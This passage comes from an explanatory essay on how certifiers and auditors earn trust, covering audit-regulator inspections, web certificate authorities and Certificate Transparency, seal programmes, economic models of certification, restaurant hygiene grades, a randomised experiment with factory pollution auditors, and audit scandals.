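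CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the audits improved as much in a year as the results suggest. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms' combined deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post puts the probability that chance alone produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000, but this doesn't rule out a change in how inspectors chose the audits. The main explanation it suggests is that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, and the dates on the four firms' inspection reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four reports had the same date the year before.

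The post acknowledges that this is speculation. Its complaint that the PCAOB had published no staff analysis of the improvement may be out of date, since PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists a staff update on the 2025 inspections, released in October. But the draft reports and the firms' objections are confidential by law, so investors can't check the supervisor well enough to tell whether the auditors became more careful or the supervisor became more lenient.

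The PCAOB, the supervisor, is also under pressure. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB cut its budget from $399.7 million for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further cut, which still needs the SEC's approval. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, describes a plan to close the office that represents investors.

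The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to find risky clients, and thinks this might allow more inspections. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) quotes him calling it the top priority. Bramwell's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* cites a report that the PCAOB may instead look less at individual audits and more at firms' quality control systems, which would take inspectors further from the accounts. The studies that found benefits from inspections all concern a programme that examined individual audits, so they offer little support for this change.

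Another option is to publish more of the inspection findings. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, by Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, examined auditors with so few clients that investors could guess which company an inspection report was about. The company's share price tended to rise after a clean report and fall after a deficient one. Investors evidently find it useful to know which audits were deficient, but inspection reports on the large audit firms don't identify the clients involved.

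### Vouching for websites

A woman who visits her bank's website needs to know that the site is real and not a thief's copy. The site sends her browser a certificate that links the bank's web address to a public key, a number the browser uses to set up a private connection. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking the applicant to place a particular code on the site.

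A browser comes with a list of trusted certificate authorities and checks their signatures on websites' certificates in a fraction of a second. Browser makers such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities to trust and require them to have regular audits.

This system is weak because almost any authority on the list can vouch for any address. If, for illustration, there were 100 authorities and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A bank that chooses an excellent authority is still exposed to the mistakes of one it has never dealt with, whereas a careless laboratory endangers only people who use the products it tested.

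In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits. The intruder created 531 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses, and may have compromised up to 300,000 users in Iran, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites reports that someone used the certificates to eavesdrop on Iranians for two months.

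DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but didn't warn the public. The fraud came to light in late August, when a user in Iran saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser. The warning appeared because Google had built a list of its own sites' genuine keys into Chrome.

Microsoft, Mozilla and Google then rejected all certificates from DigiNotar. A narrower response would have been risky because the intruder might have created more certificates that nobody had found, according to investigators quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. The decision effectively closed DigiNotar, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, and the company went bankrupt in September.

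Browser makers have power over certificate authorities because an authority's signature is useless if browsers reject it. No law gave them this power, but they have reason to use it because false certificates harm their users. Using it against a large authority is harder, since removing one breaks the websites of all its customers. When Google and Mozilla lost confidence in Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, they withdrew their trust in stages over more than a year.

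### A public record of certificates

DigiNotar's false certificates lasted so long partly because Google had no way to see them. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates that authorities issue. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without evidence that they were logged, and other browsers have adopted similar rules.

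Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a version of it to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day. The bank's website passes the receipts to the customer's browser along with the certificate. The bank, or a company it hires, watches the logs for certificates with the bank's address. If one appears that the bank didn't order, the bank can ask the authority to cancel it and can complain to the browser makers.

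To reveal whether a dishonest operator has deleted an entry, the log's software computes a short digital fingerprint of each certificate, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left. The operator signs and publishes that fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered or deleted a single certificate. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion by supplying about 30 fingerprints, since halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. The operator could still show different people different versions of the log, and they would have to compare copies to find out.

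In September 2015 Google searched the public logs and found a certificate for its own address that it had never requested. Symantec, which had issued the certificate during a test, reviewed its records and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found several more in the logs within a few minutes, and Symantec then looked again and found over 2,600 others. An outsider using public evidence had exposed errors that the attester's own investigation missed.

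The bank's customer still doesn't repeat the authority's check, and her browser does only slightly more work than before. But the bank can now see a false certificate and easily recognise it, because it knows which certificates it ordered. Discovering and reporting the fault no longer depend on the authority. A fraud can still succeed for a few hours or days before anyone reacts, and the owner of a small website may never look at the logs.

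Public records are less useful when none of their readers already knows the truth. UL Solutions' online directory can help a shop spot a forged safety mark, because the product won't be listed. But if UL Solutions has certified a dangerous coffee machine by mistake, the machine's entry will look like all the others.

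## What a certificate tells the person who relies on it

Some dangerous designs pass, so the office manager can't be sure her coffee machine is safe even if its safety mark is genuine. Her confidence should depend on how often the laboratory passes safe products, how often it passes dangerous ones, and how many of the products manufacturers send it are dangerous.

### Working out what a pass means

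In an invented example, a laboratory passes 95% of good products and 20% of bad ones. If 900 of every 1,000 products it tests are good, 855 good ones and 20 bad ones pass, so a certified product has a 97.7% chance (855/875) of being good. If only 500 of the 1,000 are good, 475 good ones and 100 bad ones pass, and the chance drops to 82.6%, even though the laboratory is just as careful.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If g is the share of applicants that are good,

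P(good, given a pass) = 0.95g / (0.95g + 0.20(1 − g)).

The calculation is easier with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a product is good by 95/20, or 4.75, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 43 to 1, and even odds become 4.75 to 1.

A laboratory that wants to make its mark more reliable should usually focus on passing fewer bad products. If half of the products submitted are good, and the laboratory passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, the manager can be 82.6% confident that a certified product is good. Passing every good product would raise that only to 83.3%, while passing just 10% of the bad ones would raise it to 90.5%.

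Manufacturers can make a certificate less informative by applying elsewhere after a failure. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, note that many certifiers don't reveal whom they have rejected, partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma. If a manufacturer can submit a bad product to three laboratories that make independent mistakes, the product has a 49% chance of passing at least one. If half of all products are good, one with a mark from any of the three then has only a 67% chance of being good. In Farhi and colleagues' model, publishing rejections leaves buyers less informed about quality, probably because sellers who fear a public rejection avoid the demanding certifiers.

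### Website seals that were a bad sign

The share of good products among applicants also depends on who chooses to apply. Suppose 10% of good sellers and 60% of bad sellers apply to the laboratory that passes 95% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. It will certify 9.5% of all good sellers and 12% of all bad ones. Its tests still separate good applicants from bad, but a buyer should trust a seller with the mark less than one without it.

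*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of online trust seals, let approved sites display its seal, typically on the pages where visitors registered or paid. To find out which sites deserved it, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

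Edelman compared about half a million popular sites. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways, but the difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, and when he allowed for popularity and for whether the address ended in .com or .org.

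This is probably because the seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that visitors had reason to doubt. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. A rival, BBBOnLine, required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

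TRUSTe's members seem to have become worse over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 later turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is lower than the 5.4% figure apparently because it covers the whole list, not just popular sites. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

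TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The changes may have been real improvements. But the rejection rate is weak evidence of careful checking, because an attester that rejected 12% of applicants at random could report the same figure.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and did not limit how much email a site could send. Edelman gave his address to one certified site, whose privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and received 485 emails a week. The site may still have followed TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, they misunderstood what it covered as well as who applied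 for it.

### How a certifier can profit from revealing nothing

If certified sites were worse than others, visitors should have learned to ignore the seal, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggested that some visitors were naive or slow to learn, so the good reputation of the early members helped later ones. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier can profit from revealing very little even when buyers understand exactly what it is doing.

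Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, each seller knows the quality of her own product, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The sellers have no other use for their products, so without a certifier they all sell at a price of 1/2, the average quality. Now a monopoly certifier offers a certificate to anyone who pays 1/2. Buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst possible product, so they offer her nothing. Every seller therefore buys a certificate.

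Since every seller has a certificate, buyers learn nothing from it and still pay 1/2, all of which the seller gives to the certifier. (At a fee of 0.49, each seller would be strictly better off paying.) The sellers would all be better off if they refused together, but buyers would assume that a seller who refused alone was the worst of them.

The certifier could instead certify only products above some standard s. Certified products would then be worth (1 + s)/2 on average and the rest s/2. The difference is 0.5 whatever the standard, so a stricter certifier has fewer customers but can't charge them more. It earns 0.5 per seller in the market with no standard, 0.4 with a standard of 0.2, and 0.2 with a standard of 0.6. If it published exact scores, it would earn 0.125, less than in any of these cases, because its best fee would be 0.25 and only the better half of sellers would pay it.

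A standard is worth having if some products do more harm than good. If quality ranges from −1 to 1, buyers won't pay for an uncertified product, since on average it would harm them. A certifier with a standard of 0 can again charge 1/2, and this time no other standard would earn it more. Its certificate excludes every harmful product but doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable one from an excellent one. This matches Lizzeri's general result that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

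Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can instead lead to full disclosure. A rival could offer to publish exact scores for a small fee, and the owner of a product worth 1 would pay it rather than sell at 1/2. The next best sellers would then follow, as in Autor's market for paintings.

Lizzeri's result also depends on assumptions listed in *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020): sellers know their quality perfectly, buyers can see whether a seller applied to be tested, and the certifier always discloses the test result. If sellers didn't know their own quality, refusing a test would reveal nothing bad about them, and Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing.

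Haghpanah and colleagues show that a certifier can profit from uninformed sellers if buyers can't see who took a test. A seller is then tempted to take it secretly and disclose only a good score, and once buyers expect this, they treat the lack of a score as a bad sign. In their model the certificate has no social value, yet the certifier takes a significant share of the asset's value. So the size of the certification industry doesn't show that certificates help anyone.

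*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) presents a newer, more hopeful model, in which a certifier that keeps splitting its findings to earn as much as possible ends up revealing the asset's true value. In one example, a landowner's plot has a 75% chance of being stable enough for a house. An engineer who sells one accurate report on its stability can be sure of a sale only if he charges less than 3/16 of the value of stable land. But suppose the land is unstable only if it has both sinkholes and loose soil, each with a probability of one half. The engineer can then sell a sinkhole report and a soil report for just under 1/8 of that value each, or just under 1/4 together, because the owner always has a reason to buy one more.

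### Why pass marks are common anyway

Most certificates still reveal only a pass, sometimes for reasons other than a monopolist's preference. Buyers can read a pass quickly, which matters when there are many of them. It also leaves less room for bargaining, because only sellers just below the threshold have a reason to argue, whereas a score out of 100 gives every seller a reason to argue for another point.

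Less detailed grades can give the public more information, because more sellers apply for them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) make this argument about sellers of middling quality in *Coarse Grades*. In the market with quality from 0 to 1, suppose a certificate costs slightly under 1/4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller with a quality of 0.4 keeps about 0.15 after the fee. She does better by staying uncertified, because uncertified products sell for about 0.25.

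Now suppose the certifier gives every product between 0.25 and 0.5 the single grade "fair" and still publishes exact scores above that. A fair product sells for 0.375. After paying for certification, its seller keeps slightly more than the 0.125 that buyers now pay for an uncertified product, so these sellers apply too. Buyers can then tell fair products from the worst quarter, and the remaining uncertainty, measured by variance, falls by three-quarters. Harbaugh and Rasmusen find that simple pass-fail grading is sometimes best.

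A pass mark also gives sellers just below it a strong reason to improve, though sellers far above or below it have little reason to change. Haghpanah and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Zapechelnyuk that gives conditions under which a pass-fail rule is best for consumers.

Sellers who choose their own test are likely to set the pass mark too low. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a test that sometimes produces no usable result, so a seller whose product fails can claim that her test produced none. She discloses any result that would raise her price above what buyers pay for an untested product, and she prefers a test with its pass mark at exactly that point. A product that barely passes is then closer in quality to the failures than to the typical pass. The paper concludes that a regulator could make prices more accurate by requiring a higher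 standard. A monopoly certifier in this model also sets a higher standard than sellers would choose, unlike the certifier in Lizzeri's model.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter-grade card after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. Some cities made restaurants display the card immediately, while others at first let owners decide.

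Jin and Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, using inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Where display was voluntary, a B or C cost restaurants little, probably because customers assumed a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection.

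Compulsory cards also raised inspection scores by an estimated 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Some of that increase came from how inspectors graded. Before the cards, scores followed a smooth curve, but afterwards far more restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. So a threshold can put pressure on the person grading as well as on the seller.

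Jin and Leslie tested whether kitchens had really become cleaner by comparing hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They estimated that compulsory cards had reduced admissions by 20%. Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's health finding in 61% of the debates it identified.

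Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% estimate and showed that it had another likely cause. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak that peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The outbreak appears to have come mainly from a single egg ranch, and egg producers responded with stricter safety measures. Cases then fell across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

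Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None had, but the analysis found a benefit about as large as the one in Los Angeles. It therefore can't show that the cards caused the benefit in Los Angeles.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that this was unlikely, since illness had been falling since 1994 and fell just as quickly in the other counties. If the cards were responsible, Los Angeles should have improved first. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is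 much more convincing, because the outbreak accounts for both the timing and the geography.

The health benefit is therefore unproven, though it could still exist. Ho and colleagues note that better study designs can't reliably detect even a large effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Other evidence also suggests customers respond to hygiene ratings. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, purchase intentions for low scorers fell by 12% relative to the others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%.

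### What a usable attestation states

A mark or a letter grade is too short to contain everything a careful buyer might need, so it should lead to a fuller statement. For the coffee machine, the laboratory might publish the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Electrical safety of one model in indoor offices, but not the pump's reliability |
| Date | Tests in March 2026 on machines from February's production |
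| Criterion | The name and edition of the safety standard |
| Method | Tests on three machines that the laboratory picked at the factory, then four unannounced visits a year |
| Assurance level | High for faults in the design, low for faults in individual machines |
| Exceptions | No test with hard water; one machine failed until the maker replaced a cable |
| Expiry | March 2028, or sooner if the design changes |

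If TRUSTe's seal had stated its scope clearly, visitors to a site that displayed it would have known that it didn't cover spam. A certificate should state its criterion along with its date, because a score means little without the scoring rules. Los Angeles restaurants averaged about 75 points on hygiene inspections in 1996 and about 90 by the end of 1998. Jin and Leslie attribute roughly 8 points of that rise to a change in the scoring rules in July 1997, before any restaurant had a grade card, and about 2 more to another change the following March. A customer who compared scores from different years would have thought that kitchens had improved much more than they had.

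The method and the assurance level help a buyer judge how often bad products pass, which mattered most in the Bayesian example. Few attesters can state this rate as a percentage, but they can at least say whether they tested the product themselves or relied on the applicant's answers. A short scale can summarise the depth of the evidence, as the proposed AI Assurance Levels would for audits of AI developers.

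Listing exceptions makes it harder for a seller to buy several tests and show only the good results. An expiry date matters most when the thing being certified can change quickly. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, so an A grade in the window could be based on a six-month-old inspection.

Even a complete statement about one product doesn't show what share of applicants are good. An attester can help by publishing how many apply, how many fail, and what later checks find among those that passed. It should also accept that people will act on its statement. TRUSTe advertised to websites that its seal would build visitors' confidence, but its terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

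## Who pays the attester and how that affects its findings

TRUSTe charged the websites it assessed. Most attesters work under this client-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the attester, and can switch to another the next year. This solves the free-rider problem, but it gives the attester a reason to report what the client wants to hear.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an attester finds a fault that its client wants to hide. Let G be everything the attester gains by keeping quiet, including the fees the client will go on paying and any side payments. Let q be the chance that people find out later, and L the value today of the future income the attester would then lose. Honesty is the more profitable choice if

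qL > G.

Some attesters would report the fault even if it cost them money, just as most of the Athens taxi drivers charged foreigners the correct fare. The inequality gives the condition under which an attester has no financial reason to hide the fault.

DeAngelo's 1981 paper on auditors explains why an auditor has an incentive both to please a client and to report honestly. An auditor who already knows a company's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a rival, so it can charge a little more than its costs without losing the job. The client can end this extra profit by leaving, which gives it some power over the auditor. But the auditor earns similar profits from its other clients, and DeAngelo treated these as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if those clients learn it has cheated.

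Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profit, and a hidden error has a 10% chance of being discovered, in which case all the other clients leave. An auditor with n clients that hides an error to keep one of them protects $1 million but risks an average loss of $0.1 million × (n − 1). Reporting the error is therefore more profitable once the auditor has at least 12 clients. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, it needs 102. This is why DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones.

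But switching is costly, so the other clients may not leave. If only a fifth of them would leave, the auditor in the first example needs 52 clients instead of 12. Managers also have personal reasons to stay with an established firm. If a deal goes badly, a board can defend its choice of adviser more easily if it hired a famous one than if it tried a newcomer. Barnett notes that no new firm joined the top group of auditors after Arthur Andersen's collapse, which fits his view that dominant certifiers can profit from cutting back on checks.

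Even a certifier that never lies may choose to learn too little. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a monopoly certifier whose customers are sellers who know only part of the truth about their own products. The certifier's most profitable set of offers reveals everything the sellers know but limits how much new evidence it gathers about quality.

### Why honest certification may need high fees

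*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models how a certifier's fee affects its temptation to cheat. In each period of the model, a new seller arrives with a product whose quality lies between 0 and 1. Buyers pay what they believe the product is worth, and they never trust the certifier again after one false report.

If checking costs nothing and the fee is p, sellers whose products have quality above 2p buy a certificate, and uncertified products sell for p. The certifier's average profit per period is therefore p(1 − 2p). The owner of a poor product would pay up to 1 − p for a false report of perfect quality, because the report would raise the product's price by that amount. A certifier paid in cash stays honest if its future income is worth at least as much as this bribe.

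| Fee | Average profit per period | Largest bribe | Periods of profit needed to outweigh the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.90 | 11.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| 0.29 | 0.122 | 0.71 | 5.8 |

A fee of 0.25 earns the certifier the most, but honesty is slightly easier to sustain at 0.29, because the higher fee reduces the bribe by more than it reduces the profit. An impatient certifier may therefore have to charge more than an ordinary monopolist. If two certifiers split the market at a fee of 0.25, each has half the future income but faces the same bribe, so each needs 12 periods of profit to match the bribe instead of 6. This is why Strausz claims that honest certification is a natural monopoly.

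Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a vaguer certificate can also make bribery less attractive. If the certifier in Strausz's example reported only whether quality exceeded 0.5, a certified product would sell for 0.75 and an uncertified one for 0.25. A false pass would then be worth 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a false perfect score. This is another advantage of simple pass marks, although they give buyers less information.

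Strausz assumes that buyers learn a product's true quality as soon as they use it. But they don't learn this about wiring, or about most of the other credence qualities for which they need attesters. If a false report had only a one in ten chance of being discovered, the six periods of profit would become sixty. Reputation therefore protects buyers least when they can't judge quality even after use, which is also when they most need an attester.

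### An experiment with factory auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of hiring and paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there had required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. The factories in the study, most of them textile plants, each hired a private firm whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

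Factories in the scheme could shop for a lenient auditor, even though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Prices suggest that many factories did. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

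All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment, and the researchers put a random half of them under a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
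- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes.

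The new system cut false passes by about 80%, but some remained: 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They passed 18 percentage points fewer readings at plants under the new system, where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms signing up.

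About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

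The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because it was the dirtiest plants that cut their pollution, and most of them remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Better reports changed the behaviour of the plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

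The four changes worked as a package, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began at once. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed between the two years. The evidence for the repeat checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that engineers might visit those plants too.

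Duflo and colleagues think the higher fee, repeat checks and random assignment depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If they weren't assigned at random, they would still win work by being known as lenient. Random assignment at the old price would leave them too little money to do the job properly.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and that the resulting fall in pollution was worth $7,300. But they raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether factories would accept a levy to pay for one. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

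### When competition makes attesters lenient

Gujarat's audit firms competed hard under the old system, and most factories wanted a cheap report that said they complied. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found a similar pattern in New York State, where private garages test whether cars meet emission standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state limited what garages could charge for a test, so leniency was one of the few ways left to attract customers. The study isn't an experiment, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but the loss of customers after a failed test is what one would expect if motorists look for garages that will pass their cars.

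*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models the same problem for bonds. The company issuing a bond can ask several agencies for a rating and buy only the most favourable, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, competition between agencies can make the market less efficient than a monopoly would, because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Agencies also inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer bonds default, so a generous rating brings a larger gain and is less likely to be noticed.

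These results seem to conflict with Lizzeri's finding that competing certifiers reveal more, but Lizzeri assumes that certifiers tell the truth and that buyers know how much each certificate reveals. In his model, sellers therefore gain little from a certifier that passes everything once a stricter one is available. By contrast, a New York motorist gains nothing from using a strict garage, because the state accepts a pass from any licensed one. So competition should increase disclosure if relying parties pay more for products with a strict attester's mark, and increase leniency if they treat all marks alike.

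Strausz's model fits this explanation. In the model, price competition leaves a single honest certifier, because buyers won't trust a certifier that they know charges too little to stay honest. Real buyers rarely know what an attester charges, although the price of a Gujarat audit would have been a useful warning if they had known it.

### Enron, mortgage ratings and breast implants

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after using outside partnerships to hide its debts. In 2000 it had paid Arthur Andersen, its auditor, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. The consulting income made Andersen easier to influence, because a company that dismisses its auditor must explain why to investors but can quietly give its consulting work to another firm.

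Andersen is also an awkward case for DeAngelo's theory. Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen lost nearly all the rest when its clients left in 2002. A firm that compared the two sums would have stood up to Enron. But the decisions were largely made by partners in Houston, for whom Enron was a much larger part of their work. Barnett lists this among the known weaknesses of reputation, because a firm can't watch all its employees and some of them gain by risking its good name. Nobody can tell whether Andersen would have behaved better without the consulting, since the audit fee alone was large enough to be worth protecting.

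With mortgage securities, the main problem was that banks could shop for ratings. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and needed high ratings to sell them. They could get provisional opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous, so a strict agency lost the fee. US Senate investigators reported in 2011 that over 90% of the top ratings given to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had later fallen to junk. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, an error that even an agency with no interest in the fee could have made.

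Some research does link rating errors to agencies' business interests. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency and found that the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

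The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to women around the world until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The implants carried the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that assessed PIP, had examined the company's design documents and quality system but had not tested the silicone in the implants. It announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial material. PIP paid for this work, but even an honest auditor that looked only at the paperwork could have missed the fraud.

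Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland is liable to patients. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. A patient who saw the CE mark probably would not have known that these checks were not generally required. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against the firm later that year, while a Paris appeal court held it liable to many other women in 2021.

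### Security reports allegedly written in advance

A company that stores other companies' data often has to show its customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on its security controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. The company being examined pays for the report, and many companies now buy it through software firms that organise the evidence and can introduce them to an auditor.

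In March 2026 an anonymous customer of one such software firm, Delve, accused it of faking the process. Writing as deepdelver (2026) in *Delve*, the customer alleged that the firm had supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor reviewed the evidence, and listed protections on its public security page that the customer had never put in place. Sacra's investor research report, *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, puts the number of nearly identical reports at 493.

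Delve denied the accusations. According to American Bazaar, it said it issues no reports and only gives auditors access to information, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of templates. The allegations remain unproven and come from an unnamed author with a grievance, but the author published the leaked reports for others to examine.

If deepdelver's account is accurate, the arrangement reversed the incentive in DeAngelo's argument. The account claims that over 99% of Delve's customers had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months. An auditor with hundreds of separate clients can risk losing one over a disagreement, but if a single software firm sends it all those clients, one disagreement could lose it all of them. deepdelver also says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks while adding a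 second certification and a security test. The low price is the same warning sign as in Gujarat, though it doesn't prove that nobody did the work.

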